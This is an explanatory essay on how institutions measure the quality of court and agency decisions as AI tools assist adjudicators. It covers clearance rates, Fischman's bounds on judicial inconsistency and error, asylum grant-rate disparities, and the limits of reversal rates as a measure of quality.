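# Measuring the Quality of Institutional Decisions When AI Assists the Decision-Makers

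## How institutions count decisions and why correctness is hard to check

Courts, tribunals and government agencies decide millions of individual cases a year. In each one, a person acting for the institution works out what happened, applies a rule and announces a result that binds the parties. This work is institutional judgment, and the people who do it are adjudicators, whether their title is judge, tribunal member or benefits examiner. Many now have AI assistance, in which a tool does research, summarises, drafts or advises while a person remains responsible for the decision.

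The cases institutions decide vary a great deal. In a civil trial, a court decides a dispute between two sides. In one large trial, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, voters and advocacy groups challenged about two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. A federal judge sitting without a jury heard some 80 witnesses and received nearly 1,000 exhibits, as the judge recounts in *Judging AI* (2025). In an asylum claim, an official or immigration judge decides whether a person who has fled one country may stay in another. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, the claim depends on whether the applicant has a "well-founded fear" of persecution, and the evidence may be little more than the applicant's own story and some reports on the country. In an unemployment claim, an examiner decides whether a worker who lost a job qualifies for benefits. American states generally deny benefits to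 workers fired for misconduct, so the decision often depends on why the job ended.

### What institutions count

Throughput is the number of cases an institution decides in a given time, and backlog is the number still waiting for a decision. The clearance rate connects the two. The National Center for State Courts' *Clearance Rates* (2023), a guide for American trial courts, defines it as outgoing cases as a percentage of incoming cases.

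In the guide's worked example, a court receives 812 new filings, reopens 162 old cases and reactivates 109 dormant ones, for a total of 1,083 incoming cases. It enters judgment in 684 cases, disposes of 137 reopened ones and places 92 on inactive status, for a total of 913 outgoing cases. The clearance rate is 913 ÷ 1,083, or 84%, and the backlog grows by 170 cases. The backlog holds steady at a rate of 100%, so it still grows at 98%, even if that is the court's best rate in five years.

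All of this is easy to record because it needs only dates and status codes. Staff routinely enter each case's filing and disposition dates, and software can do the division without anyone reading a decision. The definitions can still make the results misleading. The guide tells courts to leave reopened and inactivated cases out of the outgoing total if they cannot count the matching incoming cases. A court that ignored this advice would divide 913 by 812 and report a clearance rate of 112% in a period when its backlog grew. The 92 inactive cases also count as outgoing, although nobody has decided them.

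A careful judgment and a careless one each add one to the total number of decisions. The difference may emerge later if the losing side appeals, asking a higher body to review the decision. That body may reverse the decision (overturn it) or remand the case (send it back to be decided again), and it often does both. Where a court counts a remanded case as a new arrival, a bad first decision raises throughput because the same case closes twice.

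Court administrators deliberately separate counting cases from evaluating judges. Training slides from the International Association for Court Administration (IACA) list clearance rates and time standards among the usual performance measures and state that such measures are "never used to question a judge's decision-making or rulings". This protects judicial independence, because a manager who could score rulings could also influence them, but it also means that the routine figures give no information about whether the rulings were right. The Texas Office of Court Administration's *Clearance Rates Defined* (2025) cautions that the clearance rate is only one of several measures, but the others it refers to also concern how cases move through the courts.

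### Why a right answer is often missing

To check a decision directly, an evaluator needs ground truth, meaning an agreed correct answer, but many cases have no such answer.

Sometimes nobody can establish the facts. An asylum applicant who describes a beating in a police cell five years ago may have no documents, and the other witnesses are the police. An employer and a former employee give different accounts of the same conversation. Adjudicators decide such cases using a burden of proof, a rule about which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The rule lets them decide without knowing what happened, so they can decide as the evidence required and still be wrong about the events. An outside evaluator has only the same file, and can at best check whether the decision fitted the evidence.

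The legal standard may also be open to interpretation. The US Supreme Court held in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that a fear of persecution can be well founded even when persecution is less likely than not, and it mentioned a one-in-ten chance as an example. It declined to specify how adjudicators should apply the test. Two conscientious judges can agree on every fact in a file and still disagree about whether the risk is high enough. Researchers have tried to estimate the share of cases in which the law leaves the result open in this way, which they call indeterminacy.

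In the Texas trial, the parties disagreed about which standard governed the free-speech claim. The plaintiffs wanted strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, and the defendants wanted a more lenient one. After publishing the ruling, the judge gave the record to an AI tool as an experiment, and the tool applied strict scrutiny, as the judge had. The judge suspected that it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If so, the tool agreed with the judge almost by accident, and an evaluator who scored it by that agreement would have given it credit for favoring the side with more briefs.

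Later events seldom show whether a decision was correct. When an institution grants asylum, nobody learns what would have happened if the applicant had gone home, and when it refuses, the applicant usually drops out of its records. Even a complete history of what followed would not be enough to judge the decision, because a person who faced a one-in-ten risk and came to no harm may still have had a well-founded fear.

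Citations, by contrast, are easy to check. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a federal judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, put the same question to an AI tool. Of the 11 cases the tool cited, 10 were fake. Anyone with a legal database can confirm that in minutes, and no two checkers will disagree.

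Much legal work is harder to check than a citation but easier to check than a verdict. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, tested a research system called STARA on a list that Justice Stephen Breyer had attached to a 2010 dissent, a 43-page survey of federal offices whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss. The system recovered 93% of the heads with such protection in under an hour, and it identified at least eight more that plausibly met Breyer's criteria. Breyer's list was therefore a good but incomplete answer key, and a checker has to use judgment to decide whether the additional heads belong on it.

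Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications. Ho and Martin also asked an AI agent, a model that searches and runs software by itself, whether a federal agency had properly answered the objections in a file of 88,800 public comments. The agent produced a memo with verifiable citations in 18 minutes, but it had looked at only the top ten results of each search. A judge could confirm every citation in such a memo without learning which objections it had missed.

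Suggested questions for a hearing can't be checked against a correct set. Ho and Martin showed an audience at a judicial conference one real question from the bench and one written by a model, and the audience was divided over which was which. But resembling a judge's question is weak evidence that a question is useful. The model's questions emphasized each issue about as much as the parties' briefs did, while judges often use oral argument to press the parties on what they have avoided.

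### What AI tools do for adjudicators in 2026

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares Brazil, China and the United States and sorts the uses of AI in courts into core judicial work, court management and dealings with the public. Core judicial work matters most for the quality of decisions. In China, software finds similar past cases and drafts judgments. Brazilian courts build their own generative systems. A survey of AI projects by Brazil's National Council of Justice, *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (CNJ, 2025), listed 82 that generate text such as summaries and draft rulings. Among AI projects of all types, 92 (58.6%) were in regular use. American courts have adopted AI more slowly, through local pilots and the initiative of individual judges.

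Some of those judges are trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One magistrate judge used an AI tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several more cautious early adopters treat AI like a judicial intern and ask it only questions whose general answer they already know.

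The Texas judge compared a tool with an intern. When asked how curbside voting works, the tool summarized testimony from several witnesses within seconds and linked each statement to the transcript. The intern took far longer but wrote a more focused summary, which the judge would have preferred for use in an opinion, though the intern had been assigned only one witness on one day. The tool did worse at drafting findings, where only two or three of the 12 pages it first wrote were relevant. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far less capable than its successors, so the result is a poor guide to what a judge would get today.

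Agencies have adopted similar tools. The UK Home Office has tried AI that summarises asylum interviews and searches country information for caseworkers. Nevada's employment agency contracted with Google in 2024 for a system to draft decisions in unemployment appeals.

The survey by Jaitley and colleagues is the most careful source on how many American federal judges use AI. In December 2025 they wrote to a random sample of 502 judges, stratified by type of court, and 112 replied. Of these, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 4.5% used AI to inform decisions, 1.8% to draft documents filed in cases, and 1.8% to make decisions.

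These percentages are rough estimates. With 112 answers, chance alone could shift the headline figure by about nine points in either direction, and interest in AI may have affected who replied. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they used some tool at least rarely and then, a few questions later, ticking "I don't use AI in my work". Judges may know even less about their staff's use of AI, and some wrote that they had no idea whether their clerks used it.

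The choice of tool also matters. Federal judges favour AI built into the legal databases they already know, such as Westlaw. But Ho and Martin asked both Westlaw's survey tool and Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, to compare the open-meetings laws of ten states. Claude's answers were substantially more complete and accurate for at least seven of them.

State courts are similar. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey of 116 judges and other court professionals conducted with the National Center for State Courts, found that about half of judges and law clerks use AI for legal research. Just over 10% of all respondents said their court had built AI into its operations. Most use is therefore personal and informal, often with public chatbots, so a court that wanted to study the effects of AI would have trouble identifying the cases in which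 it was used.

Brazil's rules go further towards solving that problem. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports that judges' use of AI has soared there, but only 5.5% systematically disclose it. Disclosure to the parties is optional, but *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) explains that the court's internal systems must log AI use automatically, for purposes that include monitoring and possible audits. Researchers could use such logs to compare decisions made with and without AI assistance, which a survey of judges does not allow.

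### Speed as the reported benefit

Courts and vendors mostly describe the gains from AI in hours and cases. Thirteen early-adopting judges, interviewed for the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, named efficiency as the top benefit. Respondents to the state-court survey estimated the saving at three hours a week this year and expected more than nine within five years. Nobody timed the work, and the institute that ran the survey belongs to a company that sells AI research tools to courts. The same company's release on the previous year's survey, Thomson Reuters (2025), also gave a forecast of up to nine hours within five years. Ferrari and colleagues repeat a claim by the technology company IBM that some systems cut case processing time by more than half.

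Whole court systems also measure success by counting decisions. Nogueira (2026) reports in *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025* that Brazil's courts set a productivity record in 2025 because they decided more cases than they received, a clearance rate above 100%. This is good news for people who have waited years for a ruling, since delay is itself harmful and a correct decision can be worth little if it arrives too late. But courts can reach this rate whether or not their decisions are correct.

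Members of the judiciary of England and Wales have a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which commits it to using AI to support but not replace judicial decisions, subject to "robust testing". Any such test must measure something besides time.

Suppose a tribunal gives its members an AI drafting tool and its clearance rate rises from 84% to 105%. The members may have used the time saved to read the files more closely, or they may have begun signing drafts they had barely read. The clearance rate would be the same in either case, so other evidence is needed to show whether AI assistance made the decisions better, worse or only faster.

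Because institutions lack ground truth, they measure proxies for decision quality. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions, or of all decisions, that a higher body overturns. Agreement studies measure how often several adjudicators reach the same decision when given the same case. In a quality review, the institution's own reviewers check a sample of finished decisions for mistakes. Surveys of the parties measure procedural justice, meaning how fair they found the process that led to the decision.

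## Theory: what disagreement among judges reveals about error

When a clerk assigns cases at random, each judge on a court receives about the same mix of strong and weak claims. If one judge grants 80% of her cases and a colleague grants 20% of his, differences in the cases do not explain the gap, and some people must have won or lost because of the judge they drew. Researchers have compared judges this way since at least 1919, and many have treated large gaps as evidence that law does little to constrain decisions. But grant rates do not show which cases each judge granted, so the gap between two rates does not measure how often the judges would disagree about the same case, much less how often either would be wrong.

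Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, worked out how much judges' grant rates can establish about disagreement and error. He defines inconsistency as the probability that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases that the law leaves open, and error is the share in which the decision conflicts with the result the law requires.

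Inconsistency, unlike error, can be defined without a theory of law. Two judges are inconsistent if they would reach different outcomes in the same case, argued in exactly the same way, while working in isolation. An observer can identify this difference without knowing which outcome was right. To count errors, however, the observer must first decide what the law required, which depends on which sources bind a judge. Someone who includes moral principles among those sources will find a single required answer more often than someone who considers only the statute.

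The 2014 article and an earlier working paper of the same title by Fischman both illustrate the measures with immigration cases. The figures below come from the working paper.

### Two judges

Suppose one judge would grant a share p of a court's cases and another a share q, and let a be the share that both would grant. Only the first judge would grant a share p − a, and only the second would grant a share q − a, so they would disagree in p + q − 2a of the cases. Court records supply p and q but not a, because only one judge decides each case.

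Still, a can't exceed the smaller of the two grant rates, so the judges disagree in at least |p − q| of cases. It also can't be negative, and if p and q add up to more than 1, the two sets of grants must overlap by at least p + q − 1. The judges therefore disagree in at most p + q or 2 − p − q of cases, whichever is smaller.

The same grant rates can be compatible with very different rates of disagreement. Two judges who each grant half of all cases may grant the same half and never disagree, grant opposite halves and always disagree, or flip coins and disagree about half the time.

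Justices Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg of the US Supreme Court provide a check on the method because they sat on the same cases. In the terms from 2000 to 2009, Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ginsburg 62%. Those two rates alone imply that they disagreed in at least 33% of cases and at most 91%. They actually disagreed in 41%. Ginsburg took the liberal side and Thomas the conservative one in 37% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 4%.

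The true figure exceeded the minimum because of that 4%. Two judges disagree in exactly |p − q| of cases only if the more lenient one grants everything the stricter one grants. Each percentage point of cases that the stricter judge grants and the more lenient one denies adds two points to that minimum, so the total is 33 + 2 × 4 = 41%.

Henrik Sigstad studied panels of judges in Norway, Brazil and the United States. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) reports his finding that in up to half of the cases on which judges disagreed, the usually stricter judge was the more lenient one. For example, a judge may be tough on drug offences but lenient on white-collar crime. If this reversal occurs in a quarter of two judges' disagreements, they disagree twice as often as the gap between their overall rates of strict decisions suggests. If it occurs in half, the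 gap is zero however often they disagree.

### A court of seven judges

For a whole court, Fischman averages over all pairs of judges. He imagines seven judges who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. Across the 21 possible pairs, the average gap in grant rates is 21 percentage points, so average inconsistency is at least 21%. It equals 21% only if all seven judges rank the cases from strongest to weakest in the same order and differ only in how strong a case must be for them to grant it.

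The maximum is harder to calculate because the pairs limit one another. If two judges grant opposite halves of the cases, a third can't disagree with both on every case. The disagreement on each case depends on how many of the seven judges would grant it. A case that all or none would grant produces no disagreement, while a case that three would grant splits 3 × 4 = 12 of the 21 pairs. Disagreement is therefore greatest when the grants are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. The seven rates add up to 230%, or 2.3 grants per case, so in the most even arrangement 70% of the cases are granted by two judges and 30% by three, which gives an inconsistency of 50.5%.

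Fischman points out that judges could come close to the maximum even if they share some sense of what makes a strong claim, as they presumably do. If the parties settle the obvious cases before they know who the judge will be, only the evenly balanced ones go to judgment. Judges may then have no common ranking of the remaining cases, even if they would rank the full set of disputes similarly.

### From disagreement to error

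Differences in grant rates also imply a minimum error rate for the court. Suppose first that every case has one correct answer and that the law requires a grant in a share t of them. A judge who grants a share p must then be wrong in at least |p − t| of cases. Nobody knows t, but the average of these minimum errors is smallest when t equals the median judge's grant rate. In the seven-judge court that rate is 30%, and the judges' rates differ from it by 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30 points, an average of 12.9. So if every case has a correct answer and the judges share the work equally, the court decides at least 12.9% of its cases wrongly.

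Suppose instead that no judge ever errs. The judge who grants 10% of cases and the judge who grants 60% must still disagree in at least half of the cases. Since both are right each time, the law must allow either decision in those cases.

Between these two extremes lies a curve. If the law requires a grant in a share t of cases and leaves a further share u open, a judge who makes no mistakes can have any grant rate from t to t + u. A judge outside that band errs at least by the distance to its nearer edge. For each value of u, one slides the band up and down until the average distance is as small as possible. Fischman's formula gives these results for the seven judges:

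| Share of cases the law leaves open | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

Fischman calls this the indeterminacy-error curve. The seven grant rates rule out every combination below the curve and fit every combination above it, up to a maximum. That maximum is found by taking the arrangement with the fewest errors and reversing the right answer in every case. The judges' decisions stay the same, but each correct one becomes an error and each error becomes correct. If every case has one right answer, the seven grant rates therefore fit any error rate from 12.9% to 87.1%. A rate near the top would mean that most judges decide most cases wrongly, which Fischman considers implausible except where the law is out of date or the legal system is dysfunctional or unjust.

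The curve also covers only errors in the result, so a judge who reaches the required result for a bad reason, or grants relief but chooses the wrong remedy, does not count as mistaken.

Disagreement among judges also does not show which of them are wrong. *Statistical Precedent Allocating Judicial Attention* (2020) proposes that federal appeal courts use statistics on past decisions to find likely errors. That is a sensible way to choose which files to read first, but the judge who grants 60% of cases may be the only one on the court who applies the law correctly.

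### Asylum decisions

Fischman tried the method on asylum claims by Chinese applicants in the New York immigration court in 2003. He kept only the 2,593 affirmative claims, which applicants had filed on their own initiative and not as a defence against deportation. He counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as refusals, because applicants gave up more often when they were assigned a strict judge, so leaving those claims out would have hidden part of the judge's effect.

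Among judges who had decided at least 50 of the cases, grant rates were spread fairly evenly from 2% to 89%. Average inconsistency, the share of claims on which two judges picked at random would have disagreed, was between 28.8% and 51.7%. If every claim had one right answer, the court decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If the law allowed either decision on 20% of the claims, that minimum falls to 10%. It reaches zero only if the law allowed either decision on at least 84% of them.

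Chance exaggerates the extremes in these figures, because a judge with 60 cases can draw an unusually weak batch. Fischman corrected for this by resampling his data, but he acknowledges a problem with his method in a note in the working paper. He expected the correction to change little. In any case, most of the gap between 28.8% and 51.7% is not due to chance, so even many more cases would hardly narrow it.

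Gaps of this size have appeared for years and in more than one court. TRAC, a research group that collects American immigration records, found in *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* that 34 New York judges denied between 7.3% and 92.8% of Chinese applicants. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reported that judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York, similar to the spread TRAC found there in 2007, and from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the legal scholar Sean Rehaag told Canada's parliament that one decision-maker had granted 19% of refugee claims in 2017 and another 97%. He said very large differences remained after he accounted for country of origin and other factors.

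TRAC's ranges are a rougher guide than Fischman's figures because they come from the two most extreme judges on a court, who may have worked in different years or heard different kinds of applicants.

### Narrowing the range

Sorting cases into groups can tighten the bounds. Suppose half of a court's claims come from one country and half from another. One judge grants 80% of claims from the first country and 20% from the second, and a colleague does the reverse. Each grants 50% overall, so their overall rates are consistent with perfect agreement. But their rates differ by 60 percentage points within each country, so they must disagree in at least 60% of cases. Sorting never widens the bounds, but it sometimes leaves them unchanged.

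*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses Sigstad's data on panels, where several judges decide the same case, to set a plausible limit on disagreement among American bail judges, who normally decide alone. But judges on a panel may behave differently from judges sitting alone, because they discuss the case and may want to avoid a dissent.

Canada's Federal Court offers a third source of information, because a refugee appeal there must succeed before two judges. The first decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the second holds a full hearing and applies similar criteria. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, used the later decisions to check the earlier ones. If two judges approve the same share of claimants but one judge's claimants win more often at the hearing, that judge is probably better at identifying strong cases. Norris estimated that two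 judges with the same approval rate would still disagree about 13% of all claimants. Because the average judge approved few claimants, that means a colleague with the same approval rate would have rejected 58% of the claimants she approved.

A later version of *Judicial Errors* replaces that estimate with a lower bound that depends on fewer assumptions. Judges would disagree about at least 17% of the appeals, two and a half times the minimum that earlier methods gave. This is a lot of disagreement for a court that approves only 14% of appeals.

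The newest analysis of the American courts, *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026), is more favourable to the judges. Auerbach and Sobel examined affirmative claims filed between May 2007 and September 2014 in the 16 busiest immigration courts. They compared each judge only with colleagues who held hearings on the same day and could have been assigned the same case. Their bounds imply that two judges would disagree in between 11.6% and 37.3% of cases.

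To get a single figure, they had to assume how much unrecorded evidence affects agreement. The database contains an applicant's nationality, language and filing date, but nothing about how convincing the applicant's story was. Two judges who hear the same convincing story will both lean towards granting, so they will agree more often than the recorded facts predict. If the unrecorded evidence raises agreement as much as the recorded facts do, judges agree 78.2% of the time. Auerbach and Sobel compare this to a bench of eight on which seven judges would decide a case one way and one the other. Two judges drawn from that bench agree 75% of the time.

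They conclude that earlier work, including a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, exaggerated the problem. They are right that the earlier studies confused gaps in grant rates with disagreement. But by their preferred figure, two judges would still disagree in more than one in five cases, and a person's safety may be at stake in these cases.

Much of the agreement also comes from courts that refuse almost everyone. Judges in West Los Angeles granted 8.8% of applications, and two judges who granted applications at random at that rate would agree 84% of the time. In New York, where judges granted 55.8%, two judges agree only about 60% of the time if the recorded facts are all they have in common.

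### Consistent judges can be consistently wrong

Fischman uses an example to show that inconsistency cannot rank courts, or periods in one court's history, by how well they follow the law. Two judges on a court decide every case incorrectly and in the same way, so inconsistency is zero and error is 100%. A third judge then joins and decides every case correctly. Two of the three pairs of judges now always disagree, so inconsistency rises to 67% while error falls to 67%.

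Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that their own method has the same limit, because comparing judges with their peers misses any fault that all the judges share.

Consistency still has value because people can plan around a predictable rule, even a poor one. Justice Louis Brandeis thought it was often more important to settle a rule of law than to settle it correctly. Many would also call it unjust in itself for two equally guilty defendants to receive different sentences because they drew different judges. Others reply that the difference proves only that at least one of the sentences was wrong. *Foolish Consistency* opens with Thomas Hobbes's warning that a judge's error does not become law or oblige the judge to persist in it.

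An institution can always make its judges more consistent by restricting them, but this may lead to more errors. Stephen Legomsky, an expert on asylum law, opposed bureaucratic controls on immigration judges partly for this reason. In *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2008), he acknowledges the dramatic differences between judges but cautions against drastic responses.

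Judges who share an AI tool may agree more often because they are making the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) considers two AI systems that check the same claims, one with an error rate of 10% and the other of 5%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of the claims. If the first system also gets wrong every claim that the second does, both will be wrong on 5%. Judges who all rely on summaries from one AI tool are in a similar position, because a summary that leaves out a crucial document leaves it out for all of them.

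### Before and after a reform

Suppose the seven-judge court adopts an AI drafting tool, and a year later the judges' grant rates are 25%, 28%, 30%, 32%, 35%, 38% and 42%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 17, and a court administrator might well announce that the tool has made the court's decisions more consistent.

The bounds do not support the announcement. The minimum has dropped from 21% to about 7%, but the maximum is still 50.5% because it depends only on the total of the seven rates, which is still 230%. Inconsistency may have fallen from 40% to 10%, or it may have risen from 25% to 45% if the tool moved the judges towards a common grant rate but made them agree less about which cases to grant. Fischman warns that the ranges before and after a reform will typically overlap, and when they do, grant rates alone are not enough to tell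 whether inconsistency rose or fell. To find out, an institution has to give the same cases to several judges.

The exception is a court that refuses or accepts nearly everyone, because its judges have little room to disagree. If all seven judges granted only 5% of cases, inconsistency could not exceed 10%. The court could truthfully report an improvement, but the improvement would not be reassuring.

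American immigration courts have moved in this direction without AI. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted asylum in 5.5% of the cases they decided in June 2026, compared with more than half a few years earlier. If two judges decide the same cases and each grants asylum in 5.5% of them, they can disagree in at most 11%.

In two years, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, a number equal to about 38% of those employed at the start. Many judges who stayed also began to deny asylum more often. TRAC followed 130 who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, and three-quarters of them now deny a larger share than before, by an average of 33 percentage points.

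The two-judge formula also applies to each judge's earlier and later records. If the claims were comparable, these judges would now decide at least about a third of them differently. In that case, many of the earlier decisions were wrong, many of the recent ones are wrong, or the law leaves the outcome of many claims open. But the claims may have changed, as TRAC notes, along with immigration policy. Grant rates do not show which explanation is right.

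### Whether cases have right answers

Where a court falls on Fischman's curve depends on whether the law supplies a right answer in every case, which legal philosophers have long debated. Ronald Dworkin held that it does, although real judges may miss that answer. He imagined a judge, Hercules, with the unlimited skill and time needed to find it. On this view, the New York judges of 2003 decided at least a fifth of their claims wrongly.

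H. L. A. Hart took the more moderate position that legal rules give clear answers in most cases and that judges must use discretion in the rest. An evaluator who agrees with Hart has to estimate how often the rules give no clear answer. That share varies by field, as Surden observes in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, so an estimate for tax penalties would be a poor guide to asylum. Crowe, in *Not-So-Easy Cases*, adds a middle group between easy and hard cases, and sorts cases by how clearly a judge's intuitions about the facts and the law point to one outcome.

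The American legal realists doubted that rules decide much. Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom they took as a forerunner, described law in 1897 as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". If law is only that, a court can't get it wrong, because the court's decision is the thing being predicted. On this view, the error rate is zero by definition, and at least 84% of the New York claims had no required answer. A sceptic can accept that figure, but will have trouble explaining what an appeal court does when it corrects a mistake.

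In *Lucky in Your Judge*, Waldron argues that luck in which judge hears a case is a real moral problem that no legal system can eliminate. The luck would remain even if judges set the rules aside and decided moral questions directly, since they disagree about morality too. He also rejects Dworkin's remedy, integrity, which asks judges to interpret the law as one coherent set of principles. Judges who sincerely try to do this can still arrive at different principles.

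Data will not settle this argument. *Empirical Doctrine* contends that no imaginable empirical method could measure how determinate legal doctrine is. Fischman's method is consistent with that claim because it doesn't estimate the share of open cases. It only calculates the minimum error implied by whatever share the reader assumes.

Some scholars argue that if all or nearly all judges would decide a case the same way, that decision must be the legally correct one. The philosopher Brian Bix reasons that if law is a matter of social fact, as Hart and other positivists believe, then what the legal community agrees on is what the law means, and the whole community can't be mistaken about it. The argument would give evaluators a way to identify the correct decision in at least the easy cases.

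*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually check an AI system that grades other systems' answers. They collect several human ratings of each answer and merge them into one "gold" rating, even when the criteria allow more than one rating.

An answer key based on agreement among judges would cover few court cases. In Fischman's data, all the New York judges could have agreed on at most 16% of the claims, and we can't tell which ones because only one judge decided each claim. The argument that agreement makes a decision correct also assumes that the judges represent the wider legal community and reach their views independently. A government that replaces a large share of the judges can change what nearly all of them would decide without changing the statute. Under that argument, the new judges' decisions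 would be correct even where they contradicted what the previous judges had agreed on.

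## Court records: appeals and reversals as a measure of quality

An appeal gives an evaluator a second opinion on a decision, usually from a more senior body. Appeal judges review decisions as part of their job, so the evaluator doesn't have to hire experts to do it. The judges also have a reason to take care, because their ruling binds the parties. Court staff record the result whether or not anyone plans to study it. Some institutions use reversal rates to rate or pay their judges.

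### Three ratios from the same records

A reversal rate can be a share of appeals or of all decisions. Multiplying reversals per appeal by the appeal rate (appeals divided by decisions) gives reversals per decision.

Suppose two benefits offices each decide 1,000 claims in a year.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 300 |
| Reversals | 30 | 60 |
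| Appeals per decision | 10% | 30% |
| Reversals per appeal | 30% | 20% |
| Reversals per decision | 3% | 6% |

Office A looks worse per appeal and better per decision. A manager at either office could pick the flattering figure and report it truthfully.

Neither figure covers the decisions that nobody appealed, 900 at Office A and 700 at Office B. The appeal body might have overturned none or all of these, so if it reviewed every file, it would overturn between 3% and 93% of Office A's decisions and between 6% and 76% of Office B's. Narrowing those ranges requires an assumption about who appeals. Suppose each office made 80 decisions that the appeal body would have overturned, and claimants appealed 30 of them at Office A and 60 at Office B. The two offices then did equally good work, and both ratios are misleading.

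Reversals per appeal can be especially erratic when the higher court takes few cases. *Which Circuit Had The Highest Reversal Rate?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the Supreme Court reversed the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, in six of seven cases (85.71%) in the term that began in October 2023. The Second Circuit decides thousands of appeals a year.

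The same conflict appears in real figures. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions decides claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and later reviews its awards. Its statistical release, *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), tracks decisions in England and Wales from January 2021 to December 2025 through to any appeal.

| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
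| Appeals, as a share of all decisions | 7% | 4% |
| Reversals, as a share of appeals decided at a hearing | 65% | 80% |
| Reversals at a hearing, as a share of all decisions | 3% | 1% |

A critic of the department can report that claimants win 80% of hearings about award reviews, and the department can reply that the tribunal overturns 1% of all award reviews.

### Who appeals and who gives up

Appealing takes money, time and nerve. In April to June 2026, the UK tribunal that hears immigration and asylum cases closed 17,000 appeals. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), it struck out 17% because the appellant had not paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier, and appellants withdrew another 29%. Judges decided only 45% and allowed 38% of those, which is only about one in six of all the appeals closed.

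Benefit claimants pay no fee, but they must ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal. The department changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed after initial decisions, and 34% led to an appeal. Most people who were refused a change therefore did not appeal. Some had no case, but others may have been too ill to continue or had nobody to help with the paperwork, and the statistics do not separate the two groups.

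Unequal access to appeals can also distort the original decisions. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) analyses a formal model of a trial judge who has no personal bias but dislikes reversals. If only one side can afford to appeal, only rulings against that side risk reversal. A judge who dislikes reversals enough will favour the richer side, and her reversal rate will fall as her decisions get worse. This is a theoretical result, not an estimate of how often real judges behave this way.

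Researchers who rely on published opinions may also miss many low-income appellants. *Is Unpublished Unequal* (2022) found that in American federal appeals from 2008 to 2018, people who represented themselves were twelve times less likely to receive a published opinion than people with lawyers.

### Settlements and concessions

A company that expects to lose an appeal can pay its opponent to drop it, which keeps the faulty judgment out of the count of reversals. Government departments can concede, as the Department for Work and Pensions did when it changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19% of appeals against initial decisions and 45% of appeals against award reviews.

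These concessions change the comparison between initial decisions and award reviews. Claimants appealed 4% of award reviews, so a concession rate of 45% amounts to about 1.8% of all reviews, more than the 1% that the tribunal overturned. For initial decisions, concessions amount to about 1.3%. Adding concessions to reversals gives roughly 4% for initial decisions and 3% for award reviews. The combined rate is therefore about one and a half times as high for initial decisions as for award reviews, whereas the reversal rate alone was three times as high. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

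A department may concede an appeal because the claimant has sent new evidence, rather than because the first decision was wrong. But it could also lower its reversal rate by conceding more of the appeals it expects to lose, without improving any of its first decisions.

### How closely the reviewers look

The standard of review sets how much a reviewing body must defer to the first decision, so the body can uphold a decision it would not have made itself. American federal appeals courts reconsider questions of law from the beginning (de novo review). They overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, and many other rulings only for abuse of discretion. An appeals court is therefore more likely to overturn a decision because the judge misread a statute than because the judge believed the less convincing of two witnesses, an error that usually survives appeal.

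Reversal rates are hard to compare across institutions. The British benefits tribunal decides each claim afresh and often hears the claimant in person. This probably helps explain why it overturns 65% of the initial disability decisions that reach a hearing, far above the usual rate in an American federal appeals court.

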